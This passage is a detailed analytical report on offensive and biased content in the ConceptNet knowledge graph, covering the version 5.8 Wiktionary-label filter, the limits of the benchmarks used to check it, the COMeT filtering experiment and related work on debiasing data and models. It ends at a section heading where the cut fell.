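Image classifiers can use ConceptNet to recognise kinds of object that were absent from their training photographs. In *Improving Zero Shot Learning Baselines with Commonsense Knowledge*, Roy, Ghosal and colleagues (2020) trained a graph neural network to predict ConceptNet edges, using the roughly 500,000 edges within two hops of their category names. They then added the resulting vectors to existing classifiers. On one set of animal photographs, this raised accuracy from 65.3% to 68.7% for a classifier that otherwise relied on hand-made descriptions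 such as "furry" and "stripes". They measured only accuracy, and a test of social bias on these datasets would have revealed little because the categories were mostly animals and objects such as aeroplanes.

Their method could still be useful for the missing test. The nodes in their graph start from random vectors instead of GloVe, so the graph vectors contain no gender associations from ordinary text. Training such a system on categories of people, with hand-made descriptions that don't mention gender, could rule out GloVe as the source of any gap in the scores. The photographs could still cause a gap, so researchers would still need to compare the scores with and without the edge.

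## How does filtering with Wiktionary's labels work, and what did it do to benchmarks?

ConceptNet 5.8 leaves out definitions that Wiktionary's editors have labelled as offensive. ConceptNet's developers reported that this "caused no significant change in our semantic benchmarks". They published no figures, no count of the edges they removed and no measurement of bias. The benchmarks they had described in earlier work would hardly change if the graph lost all its slurs, so the result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Most researchers have probably never used the filtered graph, because the ready-made download is still version 5.7.

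### Clean-up before 2020

At first, the developers dealt with bad data by dropping the whole source. In 2013 they removed ReVerb, a system that extracts statements automatically from web pages, because they "couldn't filter it well enough", according to ConceptNet's *Changelog* (2019). In November 2016 they removed GlobalMind, which had helped them get started in several languages, because they did not trust its quality enough. This approach avoided having to judge individual statements, but it would have been drastic for Wiktionary, the source of most of the graph's edges.

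They also removed individual statements. Version 5.5.1, released later in November 2016, left out some vandalism from Open Mind Common Sense. Version 5.5.5, from July 2017, left out harmful statements by "disruptive or confused" contributors to the same project. According to the announcement of ConceptNet 5.5.5, earlier filters had caught some of these statements until a change in how the graph represents terms stopped the filters from working.

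The developers don't specify the change, but one made in version 5.5 is an obvious candidate. Speer and colleagues explain that until version 5.4, the graph reduced English words to their stems, so the node for "United States" was "unite state". Version 5.5 kept the words whole. A filter that lists a harmful edge under its old name doesn't match the new name, so the edge returns. If this was the cause, statements that someone had already blocked were back in the graph from November 2016 until July 2017.

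Any list of exact edges has this weakness, and node names changed again in ConceptNet 5.7. That version began to include a word's meaning in the node's name when the source separates meanings, so the noun "sense" can have a separate node for the topic of communication. The developers don't mention any filter breaking this time. A filter that uses Wiktionary's labels is less vulnerable to name changes because it acts on a definition before the definition becomes a node or an edge.

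### What the 5.8 filter does

The developers use their own program, called wikiparsec, to read Wiktionary. Suppose that X is the name of a food and also a slur for an ethnic group, and that Wiktionary labels only the second definition "offensive". According to the 2020 post on ConceptNet 5.8, the filter then works as follows:

1. Wikiparsec reads both definitions and recognises the label on the second. It looks for "offensive", "slur" and similar labels.
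2. It writes a note about the label into the metadata, the information that accompanies each definition.
3. The program that builds the graph reads this note and leaves out the second definition, so the graph gets no edge from it between X and the ethnic group.
4. The build keeps the definition of X as a food, along with any other definition that has no such label.
5. The build also leaves out edges on the blocklist, a file that the developers write by hand. They made it longer in version 5.8 to cover slurs that Wiktionary labels inconsistently.

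The label still doesn't appear in the finished graph. In a copy of ConceptNet on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, each edge from Wiktionary lists the two terms, their relation, the edge's source, the program that extracted it, its licence and its weight. There is no field for usage, so the build can only use the label at this stage.

Removing one definition is a compromise between removing the whole word and keeping all of it. Oxford Dictionaries' *Making sense of senses* describes the same choice for developers who want a word list from its dictionary, for instance for a word game. One setting removes a word if any of its senses is offensive, which would remove X entirely, including its meaning as a food. Another removes a word only if its main sense is offensive, which would probably keep X. The third removes only the offensive senses, as ConceptNet does.

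This choice suits a graph that should include facts about food. Its disadvantage is that a word people use almost entirely as a slur can stay in the graph if it also has an obscure harmless meaning. The word's remaining edges would be inoffensive, though, and looking up the ethnic group would no longer lead to the word through the deleted definition.

The same mechanism removes definitions that Wiktionary labels archaic or obsolete. The developers wanted to leave out definitions that don't help explain how people use a word now. "Nice", for example, once meant "foolish", and an edge between the two would mislead a program that reads modern text. Outdated definitions may well outnumber slurs, since a large dictionary records centuries of old meanings, but the developers give no count of either.

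### Slurs without labels

A filter that depends on labels misses any unlabeled slur unless someone adds it to the blocklist. Even a small share of missing labels can matter, because many slurs may link to the same ordinary word. Suppose a group has twenty slurs and Wiktionary labels each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. On average, two would remain after filtering, and someone who looks up the group's ordinary name would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one. If the probability of labeling each slur were 99%, that chance would be about 18%.

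Nobody appears to have published the real share for Wiktionary. The best direct evidence is the developers' remark that some cases "aren't consistently labeled", which was their reason for extending the blocklist. The low rates that Nesterov and colleagues found in other datasets are a reason for caution. But many of their terms were milder than slurs, and Wiktionary may label a much higher share of outright insults, which any dictionary editor would recognise.

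The filter's effect also depends on which labels count as similar to "offensive" and "slur", and the developers' post does not list the ones they chose. Dictionaries often separate vulgar words from words that insult people. The American Heritage Dictionary, for instance, reserves "offensive" for terms such as racial slurs and has other labels for obscene and vulgar words. Removing all vulgar words would take out many swear words that insult no group, and ignoring the label "derogatory" would probably leave in many words that insult one.

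The English labels were already somewhat old when the filter first used them. Wiktionary had changed its formatting so much within a year that wikiparsec could not parse the 2020 English edition, so the developers kept their earlier copy. The 5.8 filter therefore missed any warnings that editors had added since that copy.

They did update the French and German editions, from 2016 copies to 2020 copies. This added four years of corrections and new words to the graph, presumably including some new insults. Robyn Speer checked the results by reading "a lot of unfortunate words", but acknowledges not having looked at everything and being able to check only the English. Labels in the French and German editions are in those languages, and it is unclear from the post whether wikiparsec recognises them as reliably as English labels, so the filter may be weaker there.

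### Offensive edges that no Wiktionary label covers

The label filter covers definitions from Wiktionary, but slurs can also come from other sources. Princeton WordNet includes at least one ethnic slur for labourers, with the warning written into the definition's text. A Wiktionary label on the same word can lead the build to drop Wiktionary's definition, but the post describes no step that would then remove WordNet's edge. The blocklist could remove that edge if somebody noticed it.

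Filtering by Wiktionary's labels also can't catch offensive statements from volunteers, because those statements have no usage labels and don't distinguish between a word's meanings. If a volunteer used the name of a food as a slur, the resulting edge belongs to the same node as the food. The developers' older rules for unhelpful contributors and topics might catch it.

Even perfect labels would not affect edges between ordinary words, such as those linking "lawyer" to "dishonest" or "politician" to "statesman". The archaic filter might remove a few old-fashioned words for women in particular jobs, but only because the words are old. If the male word is still current, the graph would keep only that one.

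The filter is therefore a reasonable way to keep lists of hateful synonyms from appearing when someone looks up an ordinary word, which is the problem that prompted it. It was never likely to do much about broader bias.

### Which benchmarks?

The developers don't name the benchmarks on which they saw no significant change, but when they released version 5.5, they described a set of tests that they had built into a program for evaluating word embeddings. The tests measure Numberbatch, the embeddings they make from the graph, rather than the graph itself, so they presumably built new embeddings from the filtered graph to compare results with and without the filter.

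The table shows the tests that Speer and colleagues used in 2017 and the scores of the Numberbatch version from that period. A correlation of 1 means the embeddings rank pairs of words exactly as people do.

| Benchmark | What the embeddings have to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MEN-3000 | Rank pairs of common words by how related they are | 0.866 |
| Rare Words | The same, for rare words | 0.601 |
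| MTurk-771 | The same, for a variety of words | 0.810 |
| WordSim-353 | The same, on a small and much-used set | 0.828 |
| WordSim-353, Spanish | The same, in Spanish translation | 0.685 |
| Story Cloze Test | Choose the sensible ending of a four-sentence story | 59.4% |
| SAT analogies | Complete analogies from a US college admission test | 56.1% |

By 2018 the developers had added more word-similarity tests, including one for Chinese and one for Japanese. They may have used some or all of these in 2020.

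The benchmarks in the table don't measure whether a word is offensive or whether the embeddings treat groups of people alike. The same evaluation program had been able to test embeddings for gender and ethnic bias since July 2017, so the developers could have run those tests on the filtered version with little extra work. They may have done so, but the post on version 5.8 doesn't include any bias results.

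### Why these tests would barely notice

A word-relatedness test compares two rankings of the same pairs, one by people and one by the embeddings. Speer and colleagues use Spearman's correlation, which without ties is

correlation = 1 - 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² - 1))

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's place in one ranking and its place in the other.

Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs, the embeddings rank them perfectly, and a single pair contains a slur. People put this pair in 200th place. Then the filter removes the slur's edges, and the embeddings wrongly put the pair last. It has moved 800 places, and the 800 pairs that were below it have each moved up by one:

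sum of d² = 800² + 800 × 1² = 640,800

correlation = 1 - 6 × 640,800 ÷ (1,000 × 999,999) = 0.996

The embeddings no longer contain any information about how the two words are related, and the score has fallen by 0.004. The main MEN-3000 result also comes from 1,000 pairs, and a 95% confidence interval around its score of 0.866 runs from about 0.85 to 0.88. About five pairs would have to fall this far to lower the score by the distance from 0.866 to the edge of that interval. Comparing two systems directly on the same pairs can detect smaller changes, but the developers don't describe the statistical test behind the word "significant" or say whether they used one.

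Five slurs in a thousand pairs seems like a lot for a test of common words. If the test contains none, filtering can affect the results only through ordinary words that lost a hateful neighbour. Such a word's vector moves noticeably only if the word has few other edges, as the name of a small ethnic group might, and the word must also be in the test.

A slur can also stay in the embeddings after the filter removes it from the graph. Numberbatch takes part of its vocabulary from GloVe and word2vec, so a slur that is frequent enough in ordinary text has a vector from the text alone. That vector may still be near the one for the name of the group the slur insults, because people use the two words in similar sentences. The filter then changes the benchmark score less than in the example above, but it also does less to clean up the embeddings.

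The story test is even less informative about the filter. Speer and colleagues' program averages the vectors of the words in the story and picks the ending whose average is closest. It chose the right ending 59.4% of the time with Numberbatch and 59.9% with LexVec, embeddings made without ConceptNet. They concluded that any good embeddings would reach about 59% by this method. If embeddings made without ConceptNet do equally well, removing a few of its edges should make no visible difference.

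Numberbatch did benefit from the graph on the analogies, since word2vec solved only 48.6% of them. But there are only 374 questions, so each is worth about 0.27 percentage points, and Numberbatch's 95% confidence interval is 51.0% to 61.2%. The questions also come from college admission tests, which are unlikely to contain slurs.

Rare Words is the most likely of these tests to have shown an effect, mainly because the filter removed archaic and obsolete definitions. A rare word may have only a few edges, so losing an old meaning could noticeably change its vector. The developers' claim applies to the whole filter, so it is some evidence that removing these definitions did no general harm.

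The benchmarks were still useful for detecting large errors. If a bug in wikiparsec had discarded half of the English definitions, the scores would probably have dropped. "No significant change" is therefore good evidence that the filter did not damage the graph on that scale. It doesn't measure how many slurs the filter caught, or whether programs that use the graph treat people any better.

It also doesn't show that biased material can generally be removed without lowering a model's quality. Mehrabi and colleagues removed a much broader set of triples, and the quality of their retrained model fell.

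### How others described the result

Nayak and Bach cited the filter in June 2020, about two months after ConceptNet's developers published the raw data for version 5.8. They wrote that the developers found no significant "drop" in benchmark performance because the removed edges "were not valuable". The developers' word was "change", but the substitution matters little because no significant change implies no significant drop.

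The explanation at the end is more of a problem. The developers wrote, "As they say, 'nothing of value was lost'", which is a stock joke and also a moral judgement about slurs. Nayak and Bach turned it into the reason for the benchmark result. But edges that have no effect on these tests can still be valuable for some purpose. For example, a program that detects hate speech might well benefit from knowing which words are slurs for which groups.

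They mention the filter right after their worry about "politician" and "statesman", as an example of filtering out "offensive and biased nodes". A reader could easily conclude that version 5.8 had dealt with both the offensive nodes and the biased ones. Their own experiments used version 5.7, so they provide no evidence of how the filter affects a classifier.

The filter removed hateful terms that had lost their context, but the trade press, too, made its purpose sound broader. KMWorld's *ConceptNet continues to improve natural language understanding in latest update* describes it as part of an effort to keep "human biases and prejudices from being built into language models". This may fairly describe Luminoso's goal, especially in de-biasing Numberbatch.

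### Which version could researchers download?

In June 2021, more than a year after ConceptNet 5.8 was released, a new user named Jacques Basaldúa asked the ConceptNet mailing list where to find it. The website listed 5.8 as the current version, but the download page offered 5.7 as the latest (Basaldúa, 2021, *An updated prebuilt graph of version 5.8*). The thread shows no reply.

The filter therefore affected only some users. Anyone who looked up words on the website, or sent queries to the online service behind it, would have been using the filtered version, 5.8. But researchers who train a model on the graph usually need all of it, and the convenient choice for them was the 5.7 file, which predates the filter.

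Users could build version 5.8 themselves. ConceptNet (2020) published 47.1 gigabytes of raw data under that version number on Zenodo, an archive for research data, although one of the files still has "5.7" in its name. Users have to run a program to combine the data, such as dictionary files and volunteers' statements, into the graph. According to the page for ConceptNet's Python package, this requires a Unix computer with 30 gigabytes of memory and several other pieces of software. A researcher who only wants a list of edges has little reason to do this, especially when earlier papers used the 5.7 file and a different version would make the results harder to compare.

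In 2017, the developers advised researchers who need stable results to stay with one version, because even a minor update could change those results. They also said that old and new embeddings can't be used together, so anyone who updates has to rebuild the models that use them. This advice is sensible, but removing a slur from the newest version does nothing for the many projects that stay on an older one.

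Later research mostly stayed on ConceptNet 5.7. Mehrabi and colleagues used it for their 2021 measurements, so their figures describe the graph before the filter and can't show whether it worked. Nayak and Bach used it for the 2022 journal version of their paper, as did Boufouss and colleagues in 2026.

Common tools lead new users to the same file. *conceptnet-trim*, a small program listed on Ecosyste.ms and last updated in August 2023, cuts the graph's roughly 34 million edges to 3.4 million English ones, and its instructions give 5.7.0 as the latest version. PyKEEN, a software library for training embeddings on knowledge graphs, includes ConceptNet as a ready-made dataset. As of June 2026, it still downloaded the 5.7.0 file from 2019. A student who loads ConceptNet this way gets the unfiltered edges without choosing a version.

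No newer release has replaced either version. In August 2026, the front page of ConceptNet's blog still opened with the announcement of 5.8. The developers set up automatic deployment in that release partly to fix problems quickly, and Speer invited users to report bad edges by e-mail. ConceptNet's *An open, multilingual knowledge graph* also advises people who want a new term in the graph to add it to Wiktionary, for use in a future build. A missing "offensive" label could be added to Wiktionary too, but it would reach the graph only if someone makes a new build.

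Researchers who want filtered data without building version 5.8 would have to recreate the filter for the 5.7 file. The file records each edge's source, so they could easily pick out the edges from Wiktionary. It doesn't include the labels, so they would then have to find the definition behind each edge in Wiktionary and check whether it carries a warning. If they used a current copy of Wiktionary, they would benefit from any labels its editors have added since the developers made their copy.

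## What happens when a model is retrained on a filtered graph?

Mehrabi and colleagues retrained COMeT, a model that writes new common-sense triples, on ConceptNet data after removing every triple their classifiers rated positive or negative. People rated 60.5% of the retrained model's output as neutral towards the group it described, up from 55.8%, but accepted only 49.9% as valid common sense, down from 55.8%. The classifiers' ratings showed almost no change in bias.

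### How COMeT writes new triples

Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, wanted a model that could extend a common-sense graph automatically. They started with GPT, an early language model that had already learned from a large amount of text, and trained it further on 100,000 ConceptNet triples. Given the start concept and the relation, the model has to predict the end concept. For "take a nap" and Causes, for instance, the graph's answer is "have energy". Training makes this total as small as possible:

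loss = − sum over the words of the end concept of log P(word | start concept, relation, earlier words)

The total is large when the model gives the right words a low probability.

After training, COMeT can complete pairs that the graph doesn't contain. Human judges accepted 91.7% of its completions on a ConceptNet test set, and 59% of its triples were new. Some of the new triples are shortened copies of training triples. For example, COMeT produced (doctor, CapableOf, save life) after training on a triple that ended in "save person life".

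Other new triples rely on what GPT had learned earlier. The only training triple about mangoes was (mango, UsedFor, salsa), yet COMeT produced (mango, IsA, fruit). The same network without GPT's earlier training produced (mango, IsA, spice), and the judges accepted 83.5% of its completions. COMeT can presumably pick up stereotypes from GPT in the same way, and filtering ConceptNet would not remove them.

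### What COMeT produced about social groups

Mehrabi and colleagues gave COMeT the same 329 words for social groups that they had used to measure bias in ConceptNet. They paired each word with each of the 34 relations and kept the ten best completions for each pair, which produced about 112,000 statements. They scored these the same way as ConceptNet's triples.

On average, about 25% of the statements about religious groups had negative regard and 68.8% were neutral, leaving at most about 6% positive. For some words in other categories, as many as half of the statements were positive or negative in sentiment. Given "policeman" and the relation Causes, COMeT generated "death". It also linked one religious group to terrorism and one nationality to poverty.

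Averaged over all the words, 37.4% of COMeT's statements were loaded by sentiment, against about 5% of ConceptNet's triples. The two sets of statements are too different to conclude that the model multiplies the graph's bias by seven. Many ConceptNet triples merely link related words, while COMeT had to complete every relation equally often, including ones that make little sense when applied to people. The relation Causes normally connects events, as in (cross street, Causes, accident), and it is hard to think of a neutral way to complete it for a nationality.

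The method also gives COMeT's tenth choice as much weight as its first. In a test by Bosselut and colleagues on ATOMIC, a graph of everyday events and their effects, judges accepted 77.5% of the outputs when the model gave one answer and 56.5% when it gave ten. Part of that drop came from how ATOMIC records missing answers. A program that uses only COMeT's first choice might therefore get fewer odd or hostile statements than these figures suggest.

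A fairer comparison would be with the triples COMeT was trained on, all of which came from Open Mind Common Sense rather than Wiktionary. Mehrabi and colleagues did not report how many of these triples were loaded.

### What the story generator produced

The other model they tested, CSG, writes short stories. Guan, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Knowledge-Enhanced Pretraining Model for Commonsense Story Generation*, made it in three stages:

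1. They took GPT-2, the successor to GPT.
2. They trained it on sentences made from ConceptNet and ATOMIC triples, such as "eiffel tower is at paris". The two graphs supplied 605,000 and 709,000 entries.
3. They trained it on a collection of 98,162 five-sentence stories. In this stage the model also learned to tell real stories from fakes with shuffled, replaced or repeated sentences.

Mehrabi and colleagues wrote 30 templates for opening sentences, such as "People are discussing about XYZ", and filled them with the names of groups and places. This gave them about 3,000 prompts, which produced 12,000 sentences. In the religion category, the share of sentences with negative sentiment ranged from 0% for some words to 60% for others.

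In one prompt, people were discussing what they thought of church, and the story continued that "the church was a bad choice". In a story about Hinduism, the narrator tried to convince people that the religion was wrong. A story about Germany praised people's skills.

Many of the prompts ask for opinions, so a high share of loaded sentences is not surprising. Differences between groups are more informative, but each word had only about nine prompts (36 sentences) on average, so a few unpleasant stories could noticeably raise its score.

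These results also can't show how much of the bias, if any, came from ConceptNet, though they are good evidence that a model trained on it can produce prejudiced stories. GPT-2, ATOMIC and the collection of stories could all have contributed. Guan and colleagues had trained a version of GPT-2 on the stories without the two graphs. Running the same prompts through that version would have shown the graphs' combined effect, but Mehrabi and colleagues tested only the version trained with the graphs.

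### The filtering experiment

Mehrabi and colleagues tested their filtering only on COMeT. They passed its ConceptNet data through both classifiers and dropped a triple if either one rated it positive or negative. Then they trained GPT on the remaining triples with the same settings as before.

Both models were evaluated with the classifiers and by crowdworkers. The workers rated about 1,000 triples from each model, with three workers per triple. These triples used only the relations CapableOf, Causes and HasProperty.

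| | Standard COMeT | Filtered COMeT | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral by sentiment | 62.6% | 63.2% | Higher |
| Variance between groups, sentiment | 33.4 | 32.3 | Lower |
| Neutral by regard | 78.2% | 78.6% | Higher |
| Variance between groups, regard | 63.2 | 56.7 | Lower |
| Neutral according to people | 55.8% | 60.5% | Higher |
| Valid according to people | 55.8% | 49.9% | Higher |

Every measure of bias improved, but those based on the regard and sentiment classifiers improved only slightly. By either classifier's count, filtering removed less than 2% of the loaded statements. The standard deviation between groups fell from 7.9 points to 7.5 for regard and from 5.8 to 5.7 for sentiment.

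Human raters found a larger improvement. They rated 44.2% of the standard model's triples as loaded and 39.5% of the filtered model's, a reduction of about a tenth. If we treat each triple as an independent observation, the difference is about two standard errors, so it is probably real. Mehrabi and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so we also don't know how much two models trained on the same data would differ.

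Like ConceptNet's gender figures, these are shares of neutral statements, so they can't show whether the filter reduced insults more than compliments.

One result for religion was also worse than the averages show. The variance in neutral sentiment rose from 69.0 to 104.3, so the filtered model treated religious groups less equally by that measure. The category has only about a dozen words, so a few unusual ones could explain the increase. The variance in regard fell for the same category.

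### Why are so many statements still loaded?

The filtered model was trained only on ConceptNet triples that both classifiers labeled neutral. Even so, the sentiment classifier labeled 36.8% of the model's statements as not neutral, and the regard classifier labeled 21.4% that way.

Some of these ratings must be mistakes. The sentiment classifier agreed with people on 59.2% of the standard model's triples and 54.7% of the filtered model's. Always answering "neutral" would have scored roughly 56% and 60%, so the classifier was of little use on this material. The regard classifier did better, agreeing with people on 71.6% and 72.8%.

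But the remaining bias can't all be classifier error, because people rated 39.5% of the filtered model's triples as loaded. There are at least two other possible explanations. The classifiers may have let prejudiced triples into the training data, since they miss many such triples in ConceptNet. Or COMeT may have kept associations from GPT's earlier training, as it did with the mango.

The version of COMeT without GPT's pretraining could help separate GPT's influence from that of the triples. If that version were trained on the filtered triples and still produced as many loaded statements, GPT could not be the main source. Mehrabi and colleagues did not try this. Their result suggests that filtering ConceptNet alone has a limited effect on a model already trained on ordinary text, as nearly all text generators now are.

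### Why did the quality fall?

The overall drop in quality was 5.9 points, or about two and a half standard errors if the triples are independent. It was very uneven across the four categories:

| Category | Neutral according to people | Valid according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 55.7% → 60.2% | 41.0% → 30.1% |
| Religion | 43.5% → 51.8% | 55.5% → 45.4% |
| Gender | 56.4% → 58.9% | 63.9% → 60.3% |
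| Profession | 57.0% → 62.2% | 72.7% → 73.0% |

Weighting each category by its number of words gives almost exactly the overall drop. The origin category has about half of the words and accounts for nearly nine tenths of the drop. The religion figures probably come from fewer than 50 triples per model, so the drop in that category could be due to chance.

For professions, the model retrained on the filtered graph was rated more neutral and no less valid. So bias can be reduced without losing quality, at least on these ratings.

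This pattern is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the model got worse because the filter deleted useful facts about the groups. In ConceptNet as a whole, professions had the largest share of loaded triples and origin the smallest, so if this were the cause, one would expect the largest decline for professions. However, the shares in COMeT's training file could be different.

The filter also removed positive and negative triples that have nothing to do with social groups. For example, (sing, Causes, you feel good) would almost certainly count as positive because of the word "good". Much of common sense is about what people enjoy, fear and avoid, so a model trained without such facts may get worse at predicting causes and abilities in general. The effect could be worst where the model was already weak, as it was for nationalities.

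Or the filter may have left too few triples. Its description does not include the number removed. Losing data can do damage by itself, as it did when Jiang and colleagues deleted a large share of links at random. But COMeT seems to work fairly well with small training sets. When Bosselut and colleagues trained it on half of ATOMIC, its score for word overlap with the reference answers fell only from 14.3 to 14.0, and with a tenth, about 71,000 triples, it was still 12.7. ATOMIC is a different graph, and word overlap is a cruder measure than human ratings, but these results make it seem less likely that a modest cut in data would cause a large loss of quality.

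The raters may have contributed too. They judged whether a triple was valid common sense, and some people will accept a familiar stereotype as valid. The standard model would then get credit for stereotypes that the filtered model no longer produces. Comparing the quality of only the triples rated neutral would show whether this happened.

The cause of the drop in quality is unknown because the experiment lacks a control model trained after removing the same number of triples at random. If that model's quality also fell to about 50%, the cause would be the amount of data. If it stayed near 56%, the cause would more likely be the kind of triples the filter removed. The random cut should take as many triples from each relation as the filter did, since loaded words are probably more common after Causes than after PartOf.

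### How does this fit with ConceptNet 5.8?

ConceptNet's developers reported no such loss from their filter. The two results are compatible because the teams removed different material and tested different things.

| | ConceptNet 5.8 (2020) | Filtered COMeT (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter removes | Definitions of offensive, archaic and obsolete senses, and edges on a blocklist | Every triple with a positive or negative tone |
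| Signal | Wiktionary's usage labels and the developers' own judgement | Sentiment and regard classifiers |
| Effect on (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) | Keeps it | Should remove it |
| Effect on harmless loaded facts | Keeps nearly all of them | Removes many of them |
| What the team measured | Performance on semantic benchmarks | Neutrality, variance between groups, and validity of generated triples |
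| Reported result | "No significant change", without figures | Slightly less bias, and validity down from 55.8% to 49.9% |

The filter in version 5.8 mostly removes words that rarely appear in tests of word meaning. The tone filter removes common facts as well as insults. The raters then judged the model on statements about social groups, where any effect on those groups should be easiest to see.

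The filters also act on different parts of the graph. All of COMeT's training triples came from Open Mind Common Sense, so a filter on Wiktionary's definitions would not have removed any of them, though the blocklist might have removed a few. A COMeT trained on the same kind of data from version 5.8 would probably have performed about as well as the original and been about as biased.

Neither ConceptNet 5.8 nor the filtered COMeT establishes whether removing bias hurts performance. ConceptNet 5.8 was released without bias results, and Mehrabi and colleagues did not test a filter that removes only slurs.

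### Knowledge-graph triples and large language models

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 combine triples with much larger language models and measure social bias. None of the experiments below takes its triples from ConceptNet. Most use small collections of stereotypes assembled by researchers, so they can't show how an ordinary common-sense graph affects such a model.

Two of them use triples to look for bias that a model already has. *SCOPE* (2026) has 1,508 triples, each made of a topic and two groups, such as emotional sensitivity, gay men and straight men. A language model turns each triple into pairs of prompts that differ only in the group, so that a tester can compare the answers. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) takes a method for finding the neurons that store a fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, and applies it to stereotypes. The method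 expresses each fact or stereotype in several differently worded prompts, to avoid picking out neurons that merely react to the wording.

In *BTBR* (2024, revised 2026), Deng, Tan and colleagues go further and edit the associations out of the model. They select biased sentences from public datasets, convert them into triples, and change the weights of Llama 3 so that it no longer completes those triples the same way. For a triple stating that men are stronger than women, the edit replaces "woman" with "none".

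They test for bias by telling the model to act as a member of one group and then of another, and comparing its scores on the same questions:

difference = average over all questions of (score as one group − score as the other)²

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, this gap is the share of questions on which changing the persona makes a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. Some answers will change by chance, so Deng and colleagues also compare the gap with the effect of harmless rewording. They report that editing narrowed the gaps between personas with little loss in reasoning ability.

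They also argue that deleting prejudiced text before training may leave traces of the bias and damage the model's other abilities, because the biased and useful parts of the data are entangled. Filtered COMeT fits that description fairly well. Editing the finished model can at least change associations from its earlier training, which filtering ConceptNet can't do. But a model's accuracy under different personas is a very different measure from the tone of its statements about groups, so the two results don't show that editing works better than filtering.

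Triples can also go into a prompt. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) uses about 1,200 hand-checked triples to make image generators show a wider range of people. For a request such as a picture of a nurse, it retrieves the five most similar triples and asks GPT-4o to rewrite the request. Some of the triples have the relation "stereotyped_as", which marks the association as one to avoid, a label that ConceptNet edges lack.

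The paper's summary reports substantial reductions in bias, but its detailed results are mixed. Two of the eight image generators it tested have identical results in every column, presumably by mistake, which leaves seven distinct sets of results. Measured by how far the mix of people across all the images is from even, gender bias fell in four sets and rose in three, while racial bias fell in three and rose in four. The paper also didn't test having GPT-4o rewrite the requests without any triples, so even the improvements may not be due to the graph.

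The evidence that training large models on graphs reduces bias is weaker still. *Detecting and Mitigating Bias in LLMs through Knowledge Graph-Augmented Training* (Kumar, Kumar and Shalini, 2025) claims a significant drop in biased output, but the datasets listed in its summary don't match those in its method. Both lists also include photographs of faces, which are an odd test for a text model.

Research on retrieved text gives some idea of how ConceptNet triples in a prompt might affect a model's bias. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) tested models on questions about gender, age, race and religion, and found that stereotyped documents made the answers more biased. Prompts designed to reduce bias also worked less well when the model was given such documents. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found that retrieved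 text reduced bias overall, across more than 13 types, but that asking the models to reason step by step increased it.

The difference may well depend on what the system retrieves. Most of ConceptNet's triples about social groups are neutral, so a random handful would probably do little harm and might even help. But a search selects triples relevant to the question, so a question about whether to trust a lawyer could easily bring up the one linking lawyers to dishonesty.

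## Should offensive entries be deleted, labelled or rewritten?

The best remedy depends on the entry. Most users lose nothing if a graph deletes the edge between a group's name and a slur, and rewording can't make that edge inoffensive. "Statesman" is an ordinary word that mainly needs a counterpart for women, so rewriting suits it better than deletion. Labels could help with both kinds of entry, but only in programs that read them. Most of the relevant experiments used ordinary text instead of graphs, so their results apply only partly here.

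### What deletion costs

ConceptNet's developers deleted slurs in version 5.8 because the graph's edges "appear with no context". Links to slurs help few users and demean the people the slurs describe, so deleting them is an easy choice for a general-purpose graph.

Programs that detect abuse are an exception, because they have to recognise offensive words. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained small language models on filtered web text mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. As they raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25%, the models got steadily better at recognising toxic statements.

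Before any correction, the models trained on some 4chan data also generated more toxic text. On one test, toxicity rose from 41.4 out of 100 with clean data to 49.5 when 10% of the data came from 4chan. But the model trained on some 4chan data was easier to correct. Li and colleagues steered both models by shifting their internal activations away from toxicity as they generated text. Gentle steering lowered the clean model's score only to 36.3 but the other model's to 16.3, and it barely reduced how well either predicted ordinary text.

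The need to detect abuse is a good reason to let language models see some of it, but a weak reason to keep slurs in ConceptNet. An unlabelled edge such as (X, Synonym, immigrant), where X is a slur, makes X look like an ordinary word, which would mislead an abuse detector. Developers of these detectors would do better with a lexicon made for the purpose. Nesterov, Hollink and colleagues, in *A Knowledge Graph of Contentious Terminology for Inclusive Representation of Cultural Heritage*, mention one called Hurtlex, which sorts offensive words in many languages into categories.

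### When a word list removes harmless text

Deletion can also remove harmless material, as happened with C4, a large collection of English web pages from 2019 used to train language models. Its makers discarded every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined the pages this step removed, about 30 million of 395 million. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters were about science, medicine, law or politics. The step was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. Among the pages of this kind that the researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or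 sexual.

The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. These figures are rough because the program that identified the dialects was trained on tweets. African American English made up 0.07% of the remaining pages. By these figures, it would have made up about 0.11% without the list, so it was already very scarce before the list reduced its share further.

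Newer tests suggest the problem persists. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied the same list and six other filters to web pages from 2024 and counted how many mentions of people each filter removed. The list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. One hate-speech classifier removed far less text, but still removed about 0.9% of mentions of Western women, compared with 0.3% for men. Pornography probably explains part of the gap, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that recent open corpora often underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language.

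ConceptNet 5.8 should do much less of this kind of damage, because its filter removes one definition at a time, while C4's removed whole pages. The risk is greater for researchers who want a quick way to clean the unfiltered 5.7 download. If they deleted every edge containing a word on the C4 list, they would also remove facts about biology and health, because the list includes "sex".

### Deleting or rewriting harmful training text

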